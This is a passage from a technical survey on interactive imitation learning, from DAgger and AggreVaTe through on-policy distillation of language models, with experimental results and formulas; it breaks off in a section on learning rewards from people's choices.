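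SMILe, also from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper, adapts the idea to imitation, where the expert supplies actions and the learner observes no costs. Each round fits a policy to the expert's actions in the states the current mixture visits, then gives this policy a fraction α of the expert's remaining weight. The proof requires on the order of *T*² log *T* rounds, fewer than SEARN requires but still many.

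A mixture also keeps its bad policies. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the settings in the experiments below, the policy from the first round, a plain clone of the expert, acts in 11 percent of all steps, while the policy from the last round acts in 1.5 percent. When a mixture drives a car, it picks a policy at random several times a second, and this switching alone can make the car swerve.

### DAgger

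In 2011, Ross and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single policy that learns from all the data collected so far. They called the method DAgger, for dataset aggregation.

```
D = empty dataset
π_1 = any policy
for i = 1 to N:
    run episodes in which, at each step, the expert acts
        with probability β_i and π_i acts otherwise
    for every state s visited:
        add (s, the expert's action in s) to D
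    π_(i+1) = the policy that best fits all of D
return the policy that does best in validation
```

In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so the expert is in control for the first round and the learner for all later rounds.

Suppose the task is the five-minute drive. In round 1, the expert drives, and all 3,000 recorded states lie within 20 centimeters of the middle of the lane. Policy 2 learns to hold the wheel nearly straight. In round 2, policy 2 drives, takes the first bend too wide, and is soon a meter off center. The expert marks "10 degrees left" for that state. This label goes into the dataset but does not move the wheel, so the car continues onto the grass, where the expert marks "20 degrees left" again and again. The dataset now has 6,000 pairs. Policy 3 trains on all of them, so it learns how to steer both in the middle of the lane and when drifting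 out of it. If it overcorrects and crosses to the left side, the expert will label those states in round 3.

Keeping the old data stops the learner from forgetting how to drive in the middle of the lane. It also makes possible a proof that requires some online learning theory.

### No-regret online learning

Online learning is a repeated game. In each round a player commits to a choice, then sees what every possible choice would have cost, and pays for the one it made. The theory assumes nothing about where these losses come from. An opponent who knows the player's method may even pick them. Since no player can do well in absolute terms against such an opponent, the theory compares the player with the best single choice in hindsight. The difference is the average *regret*:

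$$\gamma_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)-\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

A method is *no-regret* if $\gamma_N$ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the losses are.

For example, suppose a player guesses a number each day, then learns the true number, and the loss is the squared difference. The true numbers alternate between 0 and 1. The best fixed guess is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 a day. A natural strategy is *follow the leader*, which makes the guess that would have done best so far, in this case the average of all past numbers. If the player starts from 0.5, the average regret is 0.119 after 10 days, 0.018 after 100 and 0.002 after 1,000.

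Follow the leader doesn't always work. If the player must answer 0 or 1 and each wrong answer adds a loss of 1, an alternating sequence of correct answers can make the current leader wrong every day. Either fixed answer is wrong only half the time, so average regret stays at 0.5. Squared loss prevents this because it is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. After a long history, one more day therefore shifts the best answer only slightly.

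DAgger is the follow-the-leader algorithm with policies as the choices. The loss $\ell_i(\pi)$ is the rate at which π disagrees with the expert in the states that policy *i* visited. The learner's choice of policy determines these states, so the examples violate supervised learning's assumption that they are drawn independently from one source. Online learning theory still applies because it allows even losses chosen by an adversary.

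### Why some policy must do well

Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest average error that any single policy could reach on the states from all *N* rounds of DAgger.

1. By the definition of regret, the average of $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ over the rounds is $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$.
2. Each $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the error of policy *i* in the states that policy *i* itself visits.
3. The smallest of *N* numbers is never above their average, so at least one policy has an error of at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on its own states.

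The good policy need not be the last one, though Bagnell reports that taking the last is often good enough in practice.

A low error on the learner's own states still has to become a low cost. Imagine that the learner drives the first *t* steps and the expert drives the rest. With *t* = 0 this is the expert's drive, and with *t* = *T* it is the learner's. Raising *t* by one changes only who chooses a single action, in a state that the learner reached, with the expert taking over afterwards. If both would choose the same action, nothing changes. If not, the cost rises by at most some amount *u*. Adding up all *T* changes gives *uT* times the learner's error on its own states. After a number of rounds of order *uT*, ignoring logarithms, the contribution of the regret is down to a constant, and

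$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

This is linear in *T* when *u* is small, whereas the classical bound for cloning is quadratic.

The proof needs a loss that is strongly convex in the policy. The number of disagreements with the expert is not convex, so DAgger trains on a convex upper bound, such as a suitably scaled squared loss. The proof covers linear models but not neural networks. Bagnell notes that the method works remarkably well outside the proven cases, probably because many learning algorithms are stable enough that one more batch of data changes their output little.

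### When mistakes can be undone

The number *u* is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over. Researchers call a problem *recoverable* when *u* is small. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), lecture notes from a course Bagnell taught, compares walking across a flat field with walking along a mountain ridge. The walker may misstep equally often in both places, but a single misstep on the ridge can be fatal.

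Suppose a slip leaves a car off the road for 20 steps, even if the expert takes over. Then *u* is 20, and an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps adds at most 20 to the cost. If the car can never get back on the road, *u* can be as large as *T*. The bound then becomes *T*²ε again, so the interaction hasn't improved it. Training on the learner's own mistakes helps only if the expert's labels show how to recover from them. If the cost just counts disagreements with the expert, *u* is at most 1.

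### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they used a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering, and a linear model learned to steer from screen images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples.

Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps all looked alike and additional ones didn't show the learner how to recover from a mistake. Bagnell puts cloning's failures at three to four per lap. SMILe still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15, although the theory calls for a number of rounds proportional to the horizon, which is about 1,000 here.

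In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the screen. The score was the distance Mario covered on random stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, DAgger averaged 2,980, or 3,030 when the expert's share of the steps halved each round. Plain cloning did much worse and again stopped improving. Mario often got stuck against an obstacle under the cloned policy, because the planner always jumps from some distance away and never has to free itself. Letting the expert take some steps in early rounds may have helped DAgger by freeing Mario, so the dataset had fewer examples of the same stuck position. SEARN and SMILe also learned to get unstuck, but neither matched DAgger at any setting the researchers tried.

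The handwriting task is closer to text. A model reads about 6,600 words one letter at a time and can use its guess for the previous letter. Without the previous letter, it got 82 percent of characters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, and always supplying the correct one during training, raised this to 83.6 percent. DAgger, which trains on the model's own guesses, reached 85.5 percent, removing about an eighth of the remaining errors. SEARN did about as well when each new classifier completely replaced the old policy, although doing this in Mario made it unstable. Ross and colleagues say full replacement worked for handwriting because only a small part of the input depends on earlier guesses.

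These models were linear, and the expert in Mario had information the learner lacked, so the learners could not match their experts. The theory predicts a clear advantage for interaction in this case.

### Learning from the expert's cost-to-go

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, which can be dangerous on a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert can only hold the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner trained only to minimize disagreement could therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

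*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) uses this example to motivate AggreVaTe (aggregate values to imitate). AggreVaTe replaces the expert's action labels with the expert's *cost-to-go*, the total cost from a given step to the end of the episode if the expert takes over. To collect one example, AggreVaTe picks a random step and lets the learner drive until then. The car then takes some action, possibly a random one, and the expert drives the rest of the way. The example records the state, the action and the cost that followed. As in DAgger, each round adds its examples to a single dataset. The next policy learns from that dataset to pick the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A swerve toward the cliff therefore gets a much higher cost than a harmless difference in driving style.

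As the number of rounds grows, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most *T* times $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average gap in cost-to-go between the best policy in the class and the action with the lowest cost-to-go in each state. The bound has no separate *u* because this gap already measures how much mistakes add to the cost. The learner can also outperform the expert, since it is trained to choose the action with the lowest cost-to-go even where the expert chose a different one.

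The method now uses observed costs, tries out actions and estimates their long-run consequences, as reinforcement learning does. Ross and Bagnell then swap the two drivers, so that the expert drives up to the random step and the learner finishes the episode and learns from its own cost-to-go. This version, which they call NRPI (no-regret policy iteration), is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it doesn't need an expert if something else supplies useful starting states.

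| Method | Who acts up to the chosen step | What the learner is told there |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Learner, sometimes with the expert's help | The expert's action |
| AggreVaTe | Learner, sometimes with the expert's help | The cost if the expert finishes |
| SEARN | Current mixture | The cost if the current mixture finishes |
| NRPI | Expert or another source of states | The cost if the learner finishes |

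In practice, users of SEARN often let the expert finish each trajectory because this took less computation. The shortcut had no theoretical justification until Ross and Bagnell showed that it is a special case of AggreVaTe.

The expert's cost-to-go can also mislead the learner. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer one is safe. The expert can drive the short road without trouble, so its cost-to-go favors that road and AggreVaTe would send the learner there, even though no policy the learner can represent would survive it. AggreVaTe also gets only one example from each episode, while DAgger gets *T* labels. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe.

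### What a label costs

All these methods need an expert who is available throughout training. Foster and colleagues' analysis of log loss showed that no interactive method beats cloning in general when both use the same number of episodes, which raised doubts about whether such an expert is worth having. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reply that the expert's effort depends on the number of labeled states. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the learner for a whole episode, has the expert label one random state from it, and updates the learner immediately.

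In the earlier example, where a rare state begins one episode in *n*, cloning uses *nT* labels on only *n* episodes, and none of them may start in that state. STAGGER can spread the same number of labels over *nT* episodes, about *T* of which will start there.

For a deterministic expert that the learner can represent, Li and Zhang bound the extra cost at about *uT* ln|Π| divided by the number of labels, where |Π| is again the number of candidate policies. They conclude that interaction is better if an interactive label costs far less than *R*/*u* times as much as a recorded one, where *R* is the range of an episode's total cost. With 1,000 steps that cost up to 1 each and a *u* of 20, the threshold is 50. On several of four simulated walking and running tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks. Their comparison leaves out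 the cost of running the learner's own episodes, which is reasonable in a simulator but less so for a car that may crash.

### States that are hard to imitate

DAgger's bound contains $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, including unusual ones that only a bad learner reaches. It can be much larger than the error on the expert's own states.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which DAgger fails because it collects labels on the states the learner visits. The learner has only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the first fork and, if it ends up on the right-hand side, right at the next two. If the learner starts with "always right", every episode yields one "left" label and two "right" labels,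 so "always right" remains the best fit forever. DAgger's guarantee still holds, because one third is the lowest error either policy can reach on those states. But "always left" would have done better on the states it visits itself, and cloning finds it with enough demonstrations. DAgger starts with "always right" only if chance carries more than three quarters of the initial demonstrations to the right-hand side, which is unlikely unless there are very few.

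A more flexible model avoids this problem, but it also benefits less from DAgger. Laskey and colleagues compared cloning and DAgger on 100 random grid worlds with a perfect simulated expert. DAgger clearly did better with linear models. With deep decision trees, which could represent the expert's policy, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate, which agrees with the theory of log loss.

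### People as labelers

The same researchers had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. All of them first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. For the next 40 episodes, they either continued with the controller or watched the robot's attempts at half speed and marked with a mouse what it should have done. The robots succeeded about 60 percent of the time after controller demonstrations alone and 40 percent after DAgger-style labeling.

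The labels were one cause. When five of the students tried to reproduce their own controller movements through the labeling interface, the correlation between the two sets of movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for reach. People steer by watching what their last movement did, and they get no such feedback when labeling, because a label doesn't move anything.

*HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, therefore lets the human decide when to take over. The learner drives until the expert sees trouble, takes the wheel and steers back to safety, and only these recoveries go into the dataset. In tests on a real car among simulated obstacles, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy did each once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too short for firm conclusions.

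Takeovers produce better labels, but the theorem applies less directly to them because, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) observes, a long correction by the expert can carry the system far from the states the learner would visit. HG-DAgger is still a standard baseline in robotics, and current work mostly changes who takes control and when. In *Reward-DAgger* (2026), the robot calls for help when a reward model signals trouble, so the human does not have to watch constantly. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) studies corrections made before an error happens. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the human's commands with the robot's instead of switching between them, and reports success rates at least 30 percentage points above HG-DAgger's on two real-world tasks.

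None of these difficulties arise when the expert is a program. The planner in the Mario experiment labeled 100,000 states without needing feedback from the controls, and a strong language model can similarly label text written by a weaker one.

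## Interactive imitation with a language model as the expert

Every prefix of an answer is a state, so a 500-token answer contains 500 states for DAgger's expert to label. No person could supply the right next token for all of them. Researchers working on text therefore first looked for a way to train a model on its own output without collecting new labels.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling* in 2015 to reduce exposure bias. It replaces some words of the human-written prefix with the model's own predictions, and replaces more as training goes on. The model therefore trains on imperfect prefixes, much as DAgger's learner does. But the label is still the next word of the original text, which may not fit the altered prefix.

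Suppose people write "Good morning" half the time and "Hello there" the other half. If the training text is "Hello there" and the model's guess, "Good", replaces the first word, the label for the second word is still "there", so the model learns to write "Good there". If the model supplies half of the first words, a quarter of the labels after "Good" are wrong. If it supplies all of them, half are wrong, and the model does best by ignoring the previous word.

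The handwriting task in the DAgger experiments did not have this problem because the image determines the correct letter, whatever the model guessed before. In ordinary text, the right continuation depends on the prefix, so a valid label must come from an expert who has read that prefix. A stronger language model can be this expert, and it is fast because it computes the probability it would have given to each token in a finished answer in a single pass.

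### On-policy distillation, step by step

Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, trace on-policy distillation to ImitKD, a 2020 system that borrowed from DAgger and trained a student on a mix of fixed text and text the student had generated. Two papers from 2023 gave the method its present form. GKD (generalized knowledge distillation), by Agarwal and colleagues, allowed training entirely on the student's outputs. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, used reverse KL as the objective.

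1. The student gets a prompt and writes an answer by sampling from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes its own probability for each token, given the same prefix.
3. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. An update makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely. The student then writes new answers.

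If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.06, the score is −2.30. If the teacher would have given it 0.9, the score is +0.41. Averaged over the tokens the student might sample, the score is the negative of the reverse KL at that prefix. These add up exactly to the reverse KL for whole answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

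Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The average is over the student's own answers, so if the sum is small, the student is close to the teacher in the states the student reaches.

A token affects every later prefix, but in practice the update usually ignores this effect. *On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu, Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) scores each token only on the immediate disagreement, because accounting for later tokens brought no improvement. This makes the method more like DAgger than AggreVaTe, which learns from the costs that follow each action.

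In an example from the same article, a puzzle asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt. A student with 4 billion parameters treated it as arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it.

### Cost and accuracy

The best-known figures come from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. After ordinary distillation on fixed text, a Qwen3 model solved 55.0 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours.

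Thinking Machines Lab tried to replicate this result. Supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with teacher-written answers brought an 8-billion-parameter student to 60 percent on the same competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, then raised it to 70 percent. Extrapolation suggests that supervised fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach that score. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth as much computation as supervised fine-tuning if the teacher's answers already existed, and a thirtieth as much if the teacher had to write them. These ratios depend on the extrapolation, but their direction agrees with Qwen3's measurements.

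In another experiment, the lab trained a model by reinforcement learning and then distilled the trained model back into the original. Distillation recovered the mathematics score in under 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Most of the difference comes from the amount of feedback, since distillation gives a score for every token and reinforcement learning gives one for the whole answer. But the 70 steps of reinforcement learning had to come first, so the result measures how few steps a student needs to copy a skill that another model has already learned.

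### Merging specialists

Many developers now use on-policy distillation to combine several models into one. They start from a shared SFT model and train a separate specialist for each field, mostly by reinforcement learning. A single student then writes answers in every field, and the specialist for that field scores them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation from more than ten teachers entirely replaced an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, *Motif 3* (2026) seven, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) five. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness and safety.

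These developers use different amounts of the teacher's output. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because scoring only the sampled token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. Motif's software can do the same, but Motif scored only the sampled token.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of merging three specialists into a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. It measured how far the merged model closed the gap between the SFT model and each specialist.

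| Method | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields at once | 88% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

SFT and on-policy distillation had the same teachers here, so comparing them is the closest thing to a test of the theory. On instruction following, SFT did slightly better than the specialist. On software engineering, where an agent works through many turns, SFT closed only 65 percent of the gap, while on-policy distillation closed 95 percent. Theory predicts this pattern if mistakes matter more over long episodes. However, the comparison covers only one model and three fields, and the fields differ in more than episode length.

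Ma and colleagues, mainly at Xiaomi, also used the method on the company's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The teachers added almost no running time because they scored finished answers while the student was still generating others.

### Taking turns with the teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student chooses every action in an episode. DAgger can let the expert choose some of them. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that repair software. Such an agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns, so one wrong guess about where a bug is can spoil the rest of the attempt.

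As in the original DAgger, the teacher acts with probability β at each turn and the student otherwise, and β falls toward zero during training. Early attempts therefore get far enough to be useful for training, while later ones consist mostly of states the student reached alone. The student trains on the teacher's version of every turn with ordinary log loss. In a second version, the student acts for a random number of turns and the teacher finishes. The researchers call this version AggreVaTe-style, although only the handover comes from AggreVaTe, and the student still learns from the teacher's actions, not from costs.

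The students, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 2,338 tasks with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT | 22.9 | 23.4 |
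| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Plain SFT accounts for most of the improvement, in large part because it taught the smaller student to submit a patch, which it did in 98 percent of attempts, up from 52 percent. DAgger-style training beat on-policy distillation in all four comparisons, though never by a large margin. It solved 18 more of the 466 tasks with the smaller student and 17 more with the larger. On 100 held-out training tasks, it led by one task with the smaller student and three with the larger.

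The reinforcement learning row is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that baseline trained on a subset of only 293 tasks, which earlier work had chosen for moderate difficulty.

Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student diverged from the teacher on the student's own attempts, using the average reverse KL per token. Under SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training. More demonstrations kept changing the student, but they no longer covered the states it reached. Under both mixed methods, the divergence dropped to about 0.10 and stayed there. Under on-policy distillation, it was still about 0.126 after 3,000 training samples, by which point the mixed methods had reached 0.10. At that stage, the student trained with on-policy distillation solved 13 percent of a 100-task subset of the benchmark, compared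 with 20 percent for the student trained with the DAgger-style method.

### Handing over an unfinished attempt

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, by Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), is a close predecessor of the second version. They first checked whether software agents drift away from their expert. The students were models that had already learned by cloning Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For ten tasks, they ran each model 50 times, used an embedding model to turn the full history at every turn into a list of numbers, and measured the distance between the student's histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. The distance between different samples of the expert's own runs stayed very low. This shows that drift exists, but it doesn't measure how much harm the drift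 does, because an embedding can pick up harmless differences in style.

Their remedy, the *on-policy expert correction*, starts with the student in control and switches to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. In one attempt, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without success. The expert took over, found the bug, wrote a patch and tested it. The researchers kept only attempts whose final code passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's turns.

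Mixing the expert's corrections with full demonstrations improved on cloning by a relative 14 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model solved 39.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified after training on 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations, which is 23 more tasks than after training on 2,000 demonstrations alone. The best result, 40.0 percent, came from 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations, while a similar total number of examples, all of them demonstrations, gave 36.0 percent. The mixture did better than either kind of data alone, which fits DAgger's practice of keeping the expert's own states in the dataset.

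Lauffer and colleagues also trained the students on their own successful attempts, with no expert. Although every example ended in working code, the smaller model hardly improved and the larger one got much worse. Training on the student's opening turns in the corrected attempts also hurt the larger model. It had solved 31.2 percent of tasks before any of this training, and it solved 40.0 percent after training on the expert's turns alone, but only 31.8 percent when the student's opening turns were included.

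One reason is that a successful attempt can contain many bad steps. Some students read the same file repeatedly and still solved an easy task. The researchers removed attempts with obvious loops, which made up under 4 percent of the data for the larger model and about 8 percent for the smaller. Leaving them in lowered the larger model's score to 36.4 percent. With them included, the smaller model scored 11 percent on SWE-bench Lite, another version of the benchmark, which was below its 13.3 percent before training.

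Loops cannot fully explain the harm to the larger model, because it remained after filtering. Thinking Machines Lab saw something similar in a setting without tasks or tests. Supervised fine-tuning of a Qwen3 model on its own samples, which in theory should change nothing, made it worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The lab suggested that this happens because any finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution. The first update therefore changes the model slightly, and after that the samples come from an outdated version of it. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps generating new samples and the teacher stays fixed.

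How long the expert should stay in control depends on whether the extra turns are worth their cost. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) argues that after a few turns the expert is working in states created by its own actions, which the student may never see. But a single turn may be too short to show a recovery, and the expert has to read the whole history even to write that one turn. On question answering, the benefit leveled off after two or three turns, while in a text-based household game, five turns worked better than one. On command-line tasks, three-turn continuations beat the best result from full demonstrations at about a sixth of the teacher's cost.

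### A common table

Li, Qiang and colleagues write these methods as one objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\;a\sim p_a}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

Each method specifies where the states *s* come from, who supplies the action *a* used as the label, and how much weight *w* each example gets. During each update, all three are fixed and only the student's log probability changes. Scheduled sampling and the variants that Lauffer and colleagues tested fit the same form.

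| Method | Who generates the states | Who supplies the label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Expert | Expert | 1 |
| Scheduled sampling | Human text with some student tokens | Human text, written for a different prefix | 1 |
| DAgger-style turns | Expert and student, with the student's share growing | Expert | 1 |
| Expert corrections | Student, then expert | Expert | 1 if the attempt passes the tests, otherwise 0 |
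| Training on one's own successes | Student | Student | 1 if the attempt passes the tests, otherwise 0 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | Log of the teacher's probability over the student's |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | How much better the outcome was than expected |

On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning differ only in the weight, so Thinking Machines Lab could add on-policy distillation to existing reinforcement learning code by changing one line. On-policy distillation and DAgger visit similar states but take their labels from different models. DAgger's log loss minimizes forward KL. Its labels can include actions the student would never have chosen, whereas on-policy distillation can only make the student's own tokens more or less likely. Several of the failures researchers reported in 2026 come from this limitation.

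### Weak students and mismatched teachers

When a student model is still poor at a task, the teacher can give little useful feedback on its text. Jang and colleagues show a small student's answers to school mathematics problems, and some of the answers stop before giving any number. On-policy distillation raised the student's accuracy on such problems from 30.7 to 35.1 percent, but lowered its success at writing code from 26.9 to 22.9 percent. Their method replaces the teacher's distribution with one between the teacher's and the student's, and moves it toward the teacher's during training. It reached 39.9 percent on mathematics and 29.0 percent on code.

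The teacher is also less useful on text it would never have written. In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter teacher was highly uncertain on a small student's incorrect solutions. The reverse KL between the two models still fell toward the end of these solutions, so their agreement there did not indicate that the student was right.

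Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, found an extreme case in which the student often kept writing after its final answer and began to repeat itself. A teacher given a repetitive prefix may well predict more repetition. Plain on-policy distillation raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 21.7 to only 25.8 percent, while training on fixed teacher answers reached 33.1 percent. Adding a loss term that taught the student when to stop brought on-policy distillation to 38.9 percent. Much of the weakness of plain on-policy distillation therefore came from the student's failure to stop, which the teacher's scores did not correct.

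Wu and colleagues let the teacher take over in the middle of an answer, as HG-DAgger lets a human driver take over from the learner. The teacher steps in when the student picks a token to which the teacher does not assign high probability. It hands back control as soon as its own token is one to which the student assigns high probability. After 60 training steps, one student trained this way outperformed plain on-policy distillation run for 279 steps.

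A stronger teacher does not always help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning to imitate its own earlier version. The student lost all of its gains, as expected. When they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to the same low level along almost the same path. Imitation copied how the teacher wrote, and the two teachers made almost the same predictions on the student's text.

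The researchers conclude that a teacher is useful only if it has something new to teach and reasons similarly enough to the student. They measure this similarity by how many of the two models' most likely tokens are the same. This helps explain why results differ so much between laboratories. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, either the student had first been trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers, or the teacher and student had started as the same model. Chen and colleagues started from a raw pretrained model and gained little from the plain method.

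Li, Zuo and colleagues also recommend, among other remedies, starting with SFT on the teacher's answers. They are also concerned about long answers, because the teacher's signal became less reliable with length and training instability started in the late tokens. An agent's episode can be much longer than any of the answers they tested.

Merging specialist models runs into the same mismatch. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) merges six specialists at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, each of which had been trained extensively and had moved far from the shared starting model. Plain distillation recovered only 30 percent of the specialists' average gain, while the paper's method recovered 97 percent. The method begins by averaging the weights of all the models. The resulting model is mediocre, but its likely tokens overlap more with every teacher's.

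### Copied errors

A student that imitates a teacher may also pick up its mistakes. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training teachers from four model families to end a list one item early in about 20 percent of their outputs, an error the students almost never made. They then distilled the teachers into the students using the students' own text, varying only the direction of KL. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, and reverse KL by less than 0.05.

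The explanation is in how the two losses treat a rare choice. Let *q* be the teacher's probability of making the error and *p* the student's. In a simplified model with learning rate η, where the student has only two options, the log-odds of the error change at these rates:

$$\text{forward: }2\eta\,(q-p)\qquad\text{reverse: }2\eta\,p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

With *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.0007, the forward rate is 0.4η and the reverse rate is 0.008η, about fifty times smaller. The reverse rate includes the factor *p* because reverse KL averages over what the student does, and this student hardly ever ends a list early. As a check, the researchers increased the reverse-KL gradient to the size of the forward one at that single decision, changing nothing else, and the students then learned the error.

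Reverse KL delays students from learning the error but does not always prevent it. Both losses are lowest when the student matches the teacher, including its errors. With five times as many training steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs ended with the student making the error as often as the teacher. Qwen3 students that already made the error in as few as 0.11 percent of their outputs learned it within the original 42 steps. A standard test that always takes the most probable token did not reveal the error in Qwen3 students, because they still usually finished the list. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend also checking a distilled model on sampled outputs.

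Because the factor *p* applies to good behavior as well, reverse KL gives almost no push, at least at first, toward a useful step that the student never takes. This is another reason to begin with SFT. The simplified model predicts which loss passes on the error but not how fast, and in longer training on mathematics the students did adopt phrases from the teacher that they had never used before.

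### Teachers that return only text

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's token probabilities, which developers of closed models often do not reveal. Methods that take their labels from the teacher's text do not need these probabilities, so Lauffer and colleagues could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their expert.

Such methods can be worth using even when the probabilities are available. In the household game, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compared short teacher continuations with reverse-KL distillation from the same teacher. After 9.9 GPU-hours, distillation still had not reached the accuracy that the continuations gave after 0.67 GPU-hours. The comparison used one student on one fairly simple game, and the student had already learned from full demonstrations.

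A text-only teacher has to write its labels instead of just reading the student's work. The major providers charge four to five times as much for a token their model writes as for one it reads, but only about a tenth of the reading price when the model rereads text it has just processed. If an expert takes over for a few consecutive turns, they therefore charge the full reading price for the student's history only once.

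## Learning a reward from demonstrations or from comparisons

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can score every token. Without one, developers can estimate a score from people's choices, which include both demonstrations and comparisons. They look for a reward function that makes the recorded choices likely, then train a policy to earn a high reward.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe the two with one formula. A person who picks an answer *y* from a set of options *C* does so with probability

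$$P(y\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'\in C}e^{\beta r(y')}}$$

where *r* is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks what has the higher reward. In a comparison, *C* contains the two answers on the screen. In a demonstration, *C* contains every answer the person could have written.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the chance that a person writes that answer.

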